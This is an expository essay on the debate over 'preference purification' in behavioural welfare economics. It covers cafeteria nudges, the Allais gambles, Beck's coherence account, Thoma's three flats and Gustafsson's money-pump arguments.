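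The demand is fair if the purifier thinks that a person already has rational preferences and that her psychology distorts them. It is less clearly fair if the purifier means only that the person ought to have these preferences, since that claim requires an account of rationality, not a psychological theory. Thoma finds this second reading more plausible. On the first, someone who takes the small flat after a bad commute must be acting against her own better judgement, which may happen sometimes but surely not every time. On the second, her purified preferences are those that her underlying desires and commitments support, whether or not she has formed them.

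### Fast and slow thinking

Purifiers might find the missing psychological account of the inner agent in dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, reflective thinking (System 2). Thaler and Sunstein use this distinction to organise the findings they discuss in *Nudge*. Purifiers could treat System 2 as the inner rational agent and System 1 as the shell around it.

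Infante and colleagues reply that this identification is hard to reconcile with the theory itself. System 1 is supposed to have evolved first, so it must once have been able to produce reasonably successful behaviour unaided. Kahneman describes it as calling on System 2 for help with particular difficulties. Nothing in this suggests that System 2 could guide a person's behaviour by itself, or that it has a complete ranking of the options.

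The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, because a capacity that evolved late can still work very well. People learn long division late and slowly, and get consistent answers. But long division comes with premises and a procedure, and reflection supplies neither for weighing pleasure against health. The critics are therefore right that slow thinking is not enough to establish the fourth property, though they haven't shown that it can't produce preferences with that property.

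They also accept that two-system models may suit some people, such as a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They are more sceptical when economists extend the models to ordinary inconsistencies. One such model explains why students are so cautious in laboratory gambles by supposing that the typical student has deliberately limited her access to cash to control her spending.

### Hume on desires

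In *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, Sugden (2021) finds a fully worked-out psychology with no inner rational agent in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). For Hume, reason discovers truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world, as a belief does, can be true or false. Desires do not represent the world. They are "original facts and realities" that come and go as one idea or feeling calls up another. A beautifully laid table, for example, can sharpen the appetite for the food on it. If preferences are desires of this kind, they cannot be erroneous.

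Sugden looks for a way for this theory to count some choices as errors. The obvious candidates are choices that rest on a false belief, which Hume was willing to call unreasonable in a loose sense. But many context-dependent choices involve no false belief. Sugden imagines drinking somewhat more than doctors recommend, cutting down when a much heavier drinker at the same pub dies of liver disease, and gradually returning to his old habit as the memory fades. He never has a figure for the risk in mind, so it is hard to say which level of drinking came from a false belief.

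He also considers taking a person's usual desires as the standard. Someone who normally wants tea at breakfast may smell coffee one morning and want that instead. He can truthfully say he prefers tea, but he is not making a mistake by drinking the coffee. Favouring calm, lasting desires over violent ones does not help either. A person's calm desire to do his job well can conflict with his calm desire to look after his children, and the strength of each varies with where he is and what he is thinking about.

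Hume himself did not always keep to this theory. He noticed that people prefer the greater good when both options are far off, then switch to a smaller one when it is near. He called this a "natural infirmity" and wrote as if the distant view were correct. Sugden argues that Hume had no grounds for this, because the person's will has changed rather than failed. The person knows his long-term interest as well as before, so he has made no error of belief, and he gives in as wilfully as he made his resolution.

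This argument depends on Hume's theory of desire, which many philosophers reject. Hausman thinks preferences are more like judgements than feelings, and judgements can be wrong. Even someone who accepts the theory might doubt that a person's momentary desires are all that matters to her welfare.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Hausman says more than most purifiers about what correct reasoning would involve. He defines a preference as a ranking that reflects everything the person considers relevant to how much she values the options. Such rankings must be transitive, because being more valuable, all things considered, is a transitive relation. They must also not depend on factors that ought to be irrelevant. Hausman says that preferences must be complete if they are to determine every choice, but he does not claim that sound reasoning will rank every pair of options.

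Infante and colleagues exploit this gap with a thought experiment. Thaler and Sunstein point out that ordinary people don't have Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM computer or Gandhi's willpower. The critics imagine a man called SuperReasoner who has all three and also knows everything in every publication and database. He is otherwise exactly like Joe, an ordinary customer who takes either the cream cake or the fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would pay a little extra for it. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, SuperReasoner's choices reveal Joe's purified preferences. Infante and colleagues ask whether he would choose the same food wherever the director put it.

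The game theorist Michael Bacharach gives one reason to think he might not. Joe may see his options one day as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and on another day as "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". He is then choosing between different things on the two days, so he does not contradict himself if he takes the cake on the first and the apple on the second. He looks inconsistent only to a theorist who has already decided that cake at the front and cake at the back are the same option. Bacharach argues that decision theory has no rule for deciding whether they are the same, so SuperReasoner could be perfectly rational in the theory's sense and still prefer whatever is in front.

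A purifier can reply that a dish's position is not a reason to value it more, and Joe would presumably agree. Infante and colleagues concede that Bacharach's argument has less force against someone like Hausman, who thinks that reasoning can identify irrelevant factors. They therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that position is irrelevant. SuperReasoner then can't judge the cake more valuable because it is in front, but he may still be unable to judge either dish more valuable. He knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but to rank the two he needs a way of trading health against enjoyment, and the critics know of no argument that a uniquely correct one exists. He also shares Joe's feelings, and so feels drawn to whatever is in front. The critics think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by acting on that inclination.

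One candidate is the principle that a rational person should not expose himself to a sure loss. Suppose SuperReasoner pays 10 cents to exchange fruit for cake when the cake is in front, and another 10 cents to change back after the director has moved the fruit forward. He ends up with the fruit he started with and 20 cents less. Infante and colleagues respond that a person can avoid such losses without having context-independent preferences. Someone who never exchanges anything can't lose money this way, although what he has then depends entirely on what he was given.

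A purifier might stipulate that a truly rational person has complete preferences. SuperReasoner would have to adopt a preference for cake or for fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But two SuperReasoners who both started out exactly like Joe could adopt opposite preferences. The director wanted to know what Joe prefers, and she has learned only that an imaginary person would have picked one or the other.

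Thoma reaches a similar conclusion even though she accepts, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is correct and that rational people therefore have precise preferences. A row of flats might differ only in their fixtures, running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful in steps as small as one door handle. Someone who cares only whether a flat is tasteful may be indifferent between any two neighbouring flats yet prefer the last to the first, which violates transitivity. To satisfy the theory, this person must strictly prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere in the row, but neither the theory nor the person's desires determine where. Economists commit what Thoma calls the precision fallacy if they infer, from the fact that a person ought to have precise preferences, that they can measure her welfare precisely before she has formed them.

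The thought experiment shows only that a customer's sensitivity to the display doesn't prove she reasoned badly, because a perfect reasoner with the same feelings could be sensitive to it too. Infante and colleagues suppose that the value of cake relative to fruit is undetermined, but they don't offer evidence that this is so for any actual customer. Some people may care so much about their health that they clearly prefer the fruit.

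### How Savage corrected himself

Savage's change of mind about the Allais gambles looks like a real case of purification, one he carried out himself. He first chose Gambles 1 and 4. Since only tickets 1 to 11 mattered to either decision, he asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he concluded that he should prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

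Infante and colleagues point out that Savage had consulted a third choice problem. His axioms require his preferences in all three problems to be consistent, but his new answer agreed with his choice of Gamble 1 and conflicted with his choice of Gamble 4. He now had three inconsistent preferences instead of two, and he resolved the conflict by trusting the third. They see nothing wrong with that, and Savage himself said that such matters call for reflection more than deduction. But he gave no reason to think that the third problem was the one in which his inclinations were sound.

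There is some reason to doubt it, because the third problem, like the first, offers a certain $500,000. If the appeal of certainty distorted his first choice, it could have distorted this one as well. The probability weighting function that Bleichrodt and colleagues use to correct patients' answers gives ten chances in eleven, a probability of about 0.91, a weight of only about 0.72. With these decision weights, the person for whom $500,000 is worth 0.8, on a scale where $2,500,000 is worth 1, prefers the certain sum, 0.80 against 0.72. If she followed Savage's method, she would decide that choosing Gamble 4 had been her mistake, but by the formula, her mistake was choosing Gamble 1. The two methods are both designed to make her preferences conform to expected utility theory, yet they purify them in opposite ways.

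### Decision weights and caution

The formula has problems of its own. In Allais's problems, the experimenter tells people the probability of every outcome. Infante and colleagues observe that someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1% probability will repeat that figure if asked. Unlike someone who commits the gambler's fallacy, she apparently has no false belief.

The correction does show that she chooses as if she had false beliefs and were maximising expected utility. This would be an error of reasoning only if she had tried to calculate expected utilities and put in the wrong numbers, which is not how people decide between gambles. Expected utility theory predicts many simple choices fairly well because people like bigger prizes and better chances, however they think about them, so its success is no evidence that they reason as the theory prescribes. A purifier could say that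 she gives the wrong weight to a probability she understands. But if the only thing wrong with her choice is that it departs from expected utility theory, this reply assumes that such departures are mistakes, which is the point in dispute.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, objects to the correction even assuming that expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory an accurate description. Her example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, no matter how many he has already eaten. Suppose he prefers four cookies for certain to an even chance of ten, which is worth five on average. Expected utility theory permits this preference. Its axioms require that his choices fit some utility function, and a function that rises more slowly with each extra cookie will fit them. The slower rise reflects his caution, since he values each extra cookie as much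 as the last.

The correction uses utilities to measure how much a person values each outcome. If it measures the Cookie Monster's values accurately, it assigns 4 to the certain cookies and 5 to the gamble, and treats his caution as a mistake. This is what Thoma means when she says that the method imposes risk neutrality. She compares it to a policymaker who makes a traveller take the right-hand road when the left-hand road would have taken him to the same place equally well. If the measured utilities instead include his caution, they are not the pure measure of his ends that the method's proponents want.

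The same could be true of the unconscious patient, for whom the corrected figures favoured the operation by 0.45 to 0.42. She may value the extra years exactly as those figures suggest and still not want to risk her life for them at such odds. Her answers to the two kinds of question were inconsistent, so she would have to change something to satisfy expected utility theory, but she could do so by becoming consistently cautious.

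### Regularisation

Bleichrodt and his colleagues recognise that it is controversial to assume people have true underlying preferences. They defend the assumption as the best available when someone must decide quickly with poor data. Infante and colleagues are willing to accept a version of this, which they call regularisation.

They compare this with an economist who studies where unemployed people live. Her model gives each job seeker one home, but some job seekers have two addresses and others have none. She has to assign each of them a location, but she would not claim to have discovered that a homeless man truly lives at the one she assigns him without realising it. In the same way, a doctor might adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility theory because she needs a consistent basis for a decision, without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

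She might choose the same treatment under either interpretation, but she could no longer say that the patient would have been mistaken to refuse it. In later work on regularisation, Sugden counts this as an advantage, because public decision-makers then have to state their value judgements openly instead of presenting them as findings about people's true preferences. Thoma wants economists to be similarly open when they err on the side of health or risk neutrality in cases that people's own attitudes don't settle.

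### An impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev express part of the critique as four axioms in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2022) and state them formally in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023). In these axioms, a context plays the same role as a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's model.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | One option is better for her than another only if she would choose it in at least one context. If she would choose it in every context, it is better. |
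| Choice context-independence | She makes the same choice in every context. |
| Normative context-independence | The same option is better for her in every context. |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, the option she chooses is the better one for her. |

If her choices never vary with the context, normative individualism is enough to derive the last two axioms. She always chooses the same option, so that option is better for her, and better in every context. Economists could then leave open why they deferred to people's choices, because every reason for doing so led to the same ranking.

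Consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence conflict when a person's choices vary with context. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the experimenters said that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% of 152 participants preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they told another group of 155 that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22% preferred it to the same gamble. For someone who would switch in this way, consumer sovereignty implies that the certain programme is better than the gamble under one description and worse under the other. Normative context-independence rules this out, so the economist has to give up one of the two axioms.

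This contradiction should not worry purifiers much, because anyone who thinks that people make mistakes has already given up consumer sovereignty. Their difficulty is that the remaining axioms, normative individualism and normative context-independence, allow a stable ranking without determining which one. Ranking the certain programme higher under both descriptions satisfies these axioms, but so does ranking the gamble higher under both, since the person chooses each option in one context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that it "might be impossible" to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. That is a fair conclusion, but the result does not rule out finding true preferences in particular cases with the help of other evidence. Sugden's opportunity criterion instead keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up a stable ranking.

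### Gaps and shifts

Purifiers could escape part of the critique if they do not need the fourth property, but some objections would remain. Even if purified preferences could vary with the context, the person facing Allais's gambles would still know the probabilities. The preferences would still explain nothing that attention does not, and purifiers would still have to explain what correct reasoning is.

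The impossibility result, by contrast, disappears if what is better for a person can change with the context. SuperReasoner's case is more complicated because it conflates two ways in which purified preferences can fall short of what an economist wants: they can depend on context, or they can be incomplete. In Bacharach's version, SuperReasoner's preferences change with the display. In the version aimed at Hausman, he has no preference between cake and fruit wherever they are placed, and only his choice changes, so his preferences are context-independent as far as they go, but incomplete.

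A purifier could therefore require preferences to be context-independent without requiring them to be complete. Thoma recommends this to economists who want to stay faithful to people's own attitudes, and cites Bernheim and Rangel's framework as one that permits it. But these economists would often have no advice to give. The cafeteria director who hoped to make her customers better off by their own judgment would get no guidance about any customer who has no preference between cake and fruit, and Sunstein and Thaler designed their argument for customers whose choices depend on the display. She could still help people avoid an overpriced tariff, because they do have a preference between the tariffs.

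*Permissible preference purification*, a direct reply to the critique, makes a similar concession. It accepts that economists cannot assume every context-dependent choice is an error, but argues against abandoning true preferences as a standard. It holds that economists should establish the source of each such choice, which determines whether they may correct it.

In the mug experiment, this would mean starting with the preferences that stay the same however the question is put. A typical student would rather have the mug than $2, and would rather have $8 than the mug, whether or not she already owns it. For sums between about $3 and $7, an economist would have to find out why owners ask for more. If a student held out for $7 because she thought she was supposed to haggle, she misunderstood the procedure, but if she had become attached to the mug in the few minutes since she received it,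 it is much harder to say what she got wrong.

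## The reply that a mistake is a lack of fit among a person's own attitudes

A student who asks $7 for a mug she has just received may have made a mistake, even if she hasn't reasoned badly, if her attachment to the mug clashes with other things she believes and wants. Some defenders of purified preferences think such a clash is what makes a choice a mistake, however the person arrived at it. They agree with the critics that nobody has an inner rational agent, and they try to explain purified preferences without one.

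### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Daniel Hausman's 2016 answer to the critics depends on his view of what preferences are. He explains in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that the considerations behind a person's preferences include her moral commitments, so her preferences need not concern her own interests. For example, Abigail may prefer that the Republicans regain a Senate majority while rightly believing that this will make no difference to her own life.

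Hausman thinks people's preferences are generally less complete and consistent than economists assume. To rank every possible state of the world, people would have to weigh a vast number of considerations, and they can't. He treats the assumption as an idealisation that is nearly true when the options are few and the context stays the same, as it may for someone who has narrowed her search for a car to a short list. He needs to claim only that we can sometimes work out what someone would prefer if she had no false beliefs or lapses of rationality, which doesn't require her to have a complete ranking inside her.

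Hausman also denies, in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, even if her preferences are informed and rational. He and Michael McPherson had already pointed out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. They proposed that a person's preferences are good but fallible evidence of what benefits her if they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and contain no rational flaw such as a cycle. An economist who accepts this evidential account needs no theory of what welfare is. She relies on platitudes that almost everyone accepts, such as that health and friendship usually make people's lives better.

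*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the rival view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. Sarch argues that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of welfare, or that they are the best evidence we have. This is a real gap, because we normally judge a witness's reliability by checking her testimony against what happened, and an economist without a theory of welfare has little to check preferences against.

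### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman illustrates purification with a man whom the critics call Joe. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would prefer fruit to cake if his preferences had no flaws. The evidence comes from Joe's other attitudes, and Joe can confirm or dispute it. Hausman sees no need to suppose that some part of Joe has already weighed everything and reached the right answer.

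Infante and colleagues reply by telling more of Joe's story and dropping the loaded word "binge". Their Joe always says that health and appearance matter a great deal to him, and that small pleasures matter too, such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He admires people who keep their resolutions but thinks that a person can become a slave to them. In the cafeteria, he has to decide whether to have this cake today, not whether health matters more than pleasure overall, and his answer depends on what has his attention. He chooses the cake when he is hungry and it is prominent on the counter, then regrets it when he is no longer hungry and is looking at his waistline in a mirror.

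Joe's regret doesn't establish that his judgment at the mirror is right. If he had found at the counter that he couldn't afford the cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking him which setting brings out his true self wouldn't settle this either, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

The strength of this objection depends on how many people resemble the critics' Joe. If someone regrets nearly every cake and never regrets fruit, even when he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, his judgement doesn't vary with the context and Hausman's inference is reasonable. The critics describe a person for whom the inference fails, but they don't show that he is typical. They also conclude that anyone who calls choosing the cake a mistake must credit Joe with a hidden capacity to weigh his aims correctly, which brings back the inner rational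 agent. That follows only if a mistake has to be a failure in how Joe weighed his aims.

### Coherence without correct reasoning

The philosopher Lukas Beck argued in 2023 that purified preferences need not be those of an inner rational agent. He thought the debate had stalled because defenders of purification denied needing such an agent but never explained what purified preferences were without one. To supply that explanation, he distinguished two conceptions of rationality. On the procedural conception, an attitude is rational if the person formed it by a correct process, such as sound deliberation. On the structural conception, which Beck took mainly from John Broome, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she formed them.

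Someone can be rational in one sense and not in the other. Suppose a billionaire offers you enough money to save humanity from destroying itself if you believe that it is raining, that the match is off if it is raining, and that the match is on. Sound deliberation might well favour accepting, if you could make yourself believe all three, but the beliefs would still contradict one another. Conversely, a person might have coherent attitudes without any deliberation of her own, because a friend noticed a conflict and suggested how to resolve it.

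Broome has formulated several requirements of structural rationality. His instrumental requirement deals with means and ends. It requires of any person, N, that whenever statements 1 to 3 are true of her, statement 4 is true of her at the same time:

1. N intends an end, e.
2. N believes that m is a means implied by e, so that she cannot achieve e without m.
3. N believes that m is up to her.
4. N intends m.

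For instance, if you intend to buy an apple, believe that you must go to the market to get one, and believe that it is up to you whether to go, you should also intend to go.

Beck applies this to Hausman's Joe. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose fruit over cake to do so, and believes that the choice is up to him. If he also intends to take the cake, he is incoherent. To establish this, an economist has to know what Joe believes and intends, but she doesn't need a theory of how his attention works or how he reached his decision.

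The argument depends heavily on Joe's belief about the means. One slice of cake won't ruin anyone's health, and Joe presumably knows this. If he believes only that he must eat fruit most of the time, he can take the cake today without violating the requirement. The critics' Joe, who wants to balance health against small pleasures, seems to violate no requirement. Beck's diagnosis fits better if Joe has made a stricter resolution, such as eating no cake this month, because his order then plainly conflicts with it.

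### The closest coherent version of a person

On Beck's account, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if she met all the requirements of structural rationality and her attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. Without the closeness condition, one could make Joe coherent by deleting most of his beliefs and desires, since someone with hardly any has very little to be inconsistent about.

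Beck suggests that we could measure closeness by the number of changes needed. Suppose someone believes that there are fewer than nine planets, that there are more planets than the square root of 81, and that the square root of 81 is nine. She can become coherent by giving up any one of these beliefs. This is fairly clearly a single change, though it may be unclear how many other beliefs she would give up along with it, since a person who thinks there are fewer than nine planets presumably also thinks there are fewer than 198.

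Counting changes works less well when some attitudes matter more than others. Suppose a person has five attitudes. Three fit together, and the other two fit together but clash with the three. Giving up the two would take fewer changes, but they might be the values she lives by. Beck replies that the requirements of rationality usually leave us a choice only between attitudes of the same kind, such as two intentions. This doesn't entirely remove the problem, because one intention can matter much more to a person than another.

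Beck also requires the person to be coherent in all her attitudes, not just those that bear on the choice at hand, because resolving one conflict might create others elsewhere. Economists cannot examine everything a person thinks, so they would have to assume that local improvements don't usually make her less coherent overall. One rough method would be to find the expected utility model that comes closest to her actual choices. The calculation would resemble what Infante and colleagues call regularisation, in which an economist adjusts data to fit a model. Beck sees a difference because he treats coherence as a standard for Joe himself, not as a convenience for the economist.

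The preferences of a more coherent Joe don't obviously matter to the real one. If Joe's welfare consisted in getting what he prefers, satisfying a preference he doesn't have would do nothing for him. Beck therefore adopts the evidential account and adds a principle he calls Evidential Extension. The principle concerns two states of the world, A and B, that differ only in a person's attitudes. In A she is incoherent, and in B she is coherent but otherwise as close as possible to how she is in A. According to the principle, if her preferences in B are good guides to her welfare in B, those same preferences are also good guides to her welfare in A.

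Beck considers the objection that if someone gave the real Joe an apple, he might trade it for a chocolate bar and even pay extra. Beck answers that the principle concerns what would be good for Joe, not what anyone should do about it, and that it might be better to persuade Joe of the apple's merits than to hand him one.

The principle is harder to defend in the case of a medical student who is torn about her career. Suppose the smallest change that would make her coherent is to give her a wholehearted wish to be a doctor. A medical career might suit that version of her but make the actual, divided student miserable. The principle is more plausible when the benefit doesn't depend on the attitudes that have changed. For example, an apple has the same effect on Joe's body whatever he intends.

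### Two coherent Joes

The instrumental requirement forbids a combination of attitudes without specifying which one must change. Joe can comply by intending to take the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. If he gives up that intention, statement 1 is no longer true of him, so he meets the requirement without intending to take the fruit. He could also stop believing that his health depends on the fruit, but Broome thinks that other requirements forbid people to drop beliefs in this way. Broome does not think that any requirement makes Joe keep his intention to stay healthy.

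Beck admits this is a serious difficulty. Replacing one intention produces a Joe who prefers fruit, and dropping another, the aim of health, produces a Joe who is free to prefer cake. Each differs from the real Joe by a single change. Beck thinks it plausible that dropping the aim of health would be more disruptive, since it would probably clash with much else in Joe's life, such as his visits to the gym, but grants that ties will often occur.

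He proposes to break these ties with general knowledge about welfare. Most people agree that living healthily is usually good for a person. This isn't enough to override the preference of someone who eats a great deal of cake and whose attitudes are coherent and well informed, because her preference is better evidence of what is good for her in particular. But when two equally close versions of a person have different preferences, the evidence from preferences is evenly balanced, and weaker evidence can decide between them. Joe's purified preference would then be for fruit.

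This is a reasonable rule for handling evidence. In Joe's case, however, the two versions cancel out, so the verdict comes entirely from the general statement about health, which favours the fruit. Purification showed only that Joe might prefer either dish, which the cafeteria director already knew. Most people would also accept the platitude that enjoying one's food is good, which favours the cake. Joe is left with his original problem of how to weigh health against enjoyment.

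Thoma objects to the proposal on different grounds. There may be good reasons to lean towards health, she writes, but an economist who does so no longer defers only to what people want and has changed what is being measured. Beck can accept this, since he treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, though he acknowledges that some defenders of purification would rather not make claims about what is good for people. Thaler and Sunstein would find it harder to accept, because they promised to make people better off by those people's own judgment.

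Joe may also change while the economist is studying him. If he eats the cake and stops caring about his health, he becomes coherent, and the closest coherent version of Joe is now Joe himself. Before lunch the evidence favoured fruit, and afterwards it favours cake. Beck thinks this is a reason for caution about policy, not an objection to his definition. But it means a cafeteria director who persuaded Joe to give up his diet could create the evidence that cake is good for him.

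### Three flats and no exchange rate

Thoma thinks that ties like Joe's are common, and that economists who overlook them commit the precision fallacy. Her three flats, which produced a cycle of preferences, show how such ties arise:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

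Someone ends up in the cycle if she compares the flats two at a time and picks whichever has more advantages. This rule leads her to prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. The rule seems sensible in each comparison, but it can't give her a consistent ranking of all three.

She can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
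|---|---|
| D over C | C, E, D |
| E over D | D, C, E |
| C over E | E, D, C |

All three orders are transitive and each requires a single change, so by Beck's measure they are equally close to her actual attitudes, but each ranks a different flat first. Platitudes about welfare are unlikely to help choose among them, because nearly everyone agrees that space, short journeys and green surroundings are all good.

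Her wants need not be vague for this to happen. She may like a flat more for every extra square metre, every minute off the journey and every metre nearer to open country, but have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for another. This differs from being indifferent between, say, C and D. If D has 60 square metres and she is exactly indifferent, she ought to clearly prefer a flat in D's building with 61 square metres to C. More likely she would find that choice just as hard. There may be a range of sizes over which her attitudes don't settle whether she should prefer the flat in D's building, yet expected utility theory requires her to have a precise threshold. If she picks one arbitrarily, the bad commute or the pictures on the estate agent's wall may well determine which.

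Vague desires have a similar effect. Thoma's example of a row of flats running from tacky to tasteful involves someone who cares only whether a flat is tasteful. That is artificial, but her point also applies to people who see degrees of taste and care about other things. Someone who ignores tiny differences in fixtures may decide each comparison on size or price instead. After many such decisions, she can end up in a flat so tacky that its other merits don't make up for it.

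A person might become precise in two ways. She could refine her desires, for instance by deciding exactly which door handles count as tasteful. An economist who insisted on this would be correcting her ends, which purification was meant to avoid. Or she could leave her desires vague and draw an arbitrary line in order to choose. Thoma suggests that what is good for her may then remain indeterminate, since a different line would have served her desires just as well. Economists could ask people to make up their minds, but then they wouldn't need a model of purified preferences, and they can't ask everyone about everything.

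Treating one of a person's conflicting preferences as the true one leads to overcorrection. Someone who keeps changing her mind between two flats, without losing anything by it, may be irrational by the standards of expected utility theory, but she isn't acting against her interests. A policymaker who steers her towards one of them interferes without making her better off. Typical nudges also don't make people more coherent. Moving the sweets away from the checkout reduces purchases of sweets, whether or not the customers' preferences were coherent.

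### Caution in the Allais gambles

People who choose Gambles 1 and 4 in the Allais problem can likewise become consistent in two ways. They can choose cautiously (Gambles 1 and 3) or boldly (Gambles 2 and 4). Each way changes one preference, so the lack of fit doesn't determine which preference is the mistake.

To settle the matter, an economist must know how cautious a person is as well as how much she values money. Suppose that every extra dollar is worth the same to her. Gamble 1 pays a certain $500,000 and Gamble 2 pays $695,000 on average, while Gamble 3 pays $55,000 on average and Gamble 4 pays $250,000. If she simply maximised the average, she would choose 2 and 4. But expected utility theory also allows her to be cautious, like the Cookie Monster, and choose 1 and 3.

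Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact determines this. People may have no settled attitude to risk of the kind the theory can represent. She offers no direct evidence, but the hypothesis would help explain why the frequency of Allais choices varies so much between experimental designs. Random slips could also explain some of this variation.

Hausman questions whether choosing 1 and 4 is incoherent at all, pointing out that some theories of rational choice permit it. Anyone who defines mistakes as violations of structural rationality needs a list of its requirements, and on some defensible lists the typical Allais choices need no correction.

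### Why a cycle can cost money

Thoma considers money-pump arguments the most persuasive case for expected utility theory. These arguments aim to show that a person with inconsistent preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

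A candidate who knew that the dean would make exactly these three offers could protect herself. She would foresee that if she made the second exchange, she would also make the third and end up back where she began. She would therefore stop after the first exchange, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had.

Gustafsson responds with a scheme that works even against someone with perfect foresight. Applied to Thoma's flats, the scheme starts with a tenant who has the lease on Flat C. An estate agent tells her that he will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one. He will first offer to leave her alone in Flat C for €50. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange C for E, and if she refuses again, he will offer to exchange C for D.

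She works backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers D to C. At the middle offer she would therefore choose E over D. So when the agent makes his first offer, she is choosing between E and paying €50 to keep C. If she prefers C to E by more than €50, she pays. She could have kept the flat for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows that, given her preferences, she would not refuse them all.

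Gustafsson claims that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, so his argument doesn't depend on how common such estate agents are, and they are rare. The argument also assumes that at each stage the tenant considers only the options still open to her. If it succeeds, it gives her a reason to abandon the cycle, but no reason to reverse one of the three preferences in particular, since she would be safe from the agent whether she ranked C, D or E first.

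### The person who never trades

Infante and colleagues offer the counterexample of a person who never exchanges anything. Her choices reveal no stable ranking of the flats, yet the estate agent could not profit from her.

Gustafsson argues that people can't escape a money pump by refusing to pay, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to pay some amount for it, however small. If the tenant would never give up anything to move from C to D, she doesn't prefer D. This protects the argument against cyclic preferences, but it doesn't affect the critics' point. They deny that a person must have a preference between C and D, and someone who has none isn't caught in a cycle.

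It is harder to construct a money pump against incomplete preferences. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange, even if the apple is slightly bruised. She has a sound apple, and a trader offers to swap it for a choice between a bruised apple and the orange. She may accept, since the orange is no worse than her apple by her own standards. She may then take the bruised apple, since it is no worse than the orange, and end up with something clearly worse than what she had. But her preferences do not force her to do this. She may just as well take the orange, in which case she has lost nothing.

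Gustafsson still thinks there is a compelling argument of this kind for completeness. He reasons that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one of those choices must be irrational. A person could avoid the bad sequence by remembering the sound apple she gave up and refusing the bruised one for that reason. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows formally that a suitable rule for choosing can protect someone from exploitation while leaving her preferences incomplete. The dispute is then about whether a rational person may consider options that are no longer available. Gustafsson assumes that she may not, though refusing the bruised apple on these grounds seems sensible.

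In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) considers a different problem, about how people who care about several unlike things should choose under uncertainty. He asks whether it might show that rationality requires complete preferences, and in response develops a new theory of choice for people with incomplete preferences.

*Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that completeness is neither a convincing requirement of rationality nor a plausible description of people. It uses incomplete preferences to explain several behaviours that psychologists usually regard as anomalies, including the gap between owners' and buyers' prices. A student might have no preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7, and keep whatever she has unless the alternative is clearly better. She would then demand $7 as an owner and offer $3 as a buyer without making a mistake in either role. By itself,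 this rule doesn't explain why the choosers, who had neither given up money nor received a mug, valued the mug almost as little as the buyers did.

### The source of a choice

If some context-dependent choices are mistakes and others fill a gap in a person's preferences, an economist has to find out which kind she is dealing with. Abrahamson takes roughly this position in *Permissible preference purification* and adds that knowing the source of a choice can sometimes support a decisive judgement about welfare. For example, Joe might take the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, because he forgot his resolution, or because he has never settled how much a moment's pleasure is worth to him. All three could produce the same pattern in the cafeteria's sales records, but only the first two involve something definite that he would want to correct.

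Thoma leaves room for such corrections. Her argument applies only where people's attitudes are unsettled, and she accepts that preferences sometimes misrepresent what a person's underlying desires support. She also mentions a harder kind of case, in which the desires are precise but only an inconsistent set of preferences can capture them. One of Gustafsson's examples might be such a case. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each of those choices she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. An economist would have to either tell her that there is something wrong with wanting sweet coffee and little sugar in this way, or give up consistency as a condition on her welfare.

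It is therefore easier to tell from coherence that something is wrong with a set of attitudes than to tell which attitude is wrong. Coherence can also identify the wrong attitude when one way of resolving the conflict would change much less than any other. If Joe has built his life around managing his diabetes and orders a cake in a moment of distraction, giving up the order is a far smaller change than giving up the aim. Beck's definition then clearly counts the order as the mistake, without appeal to platitudes.

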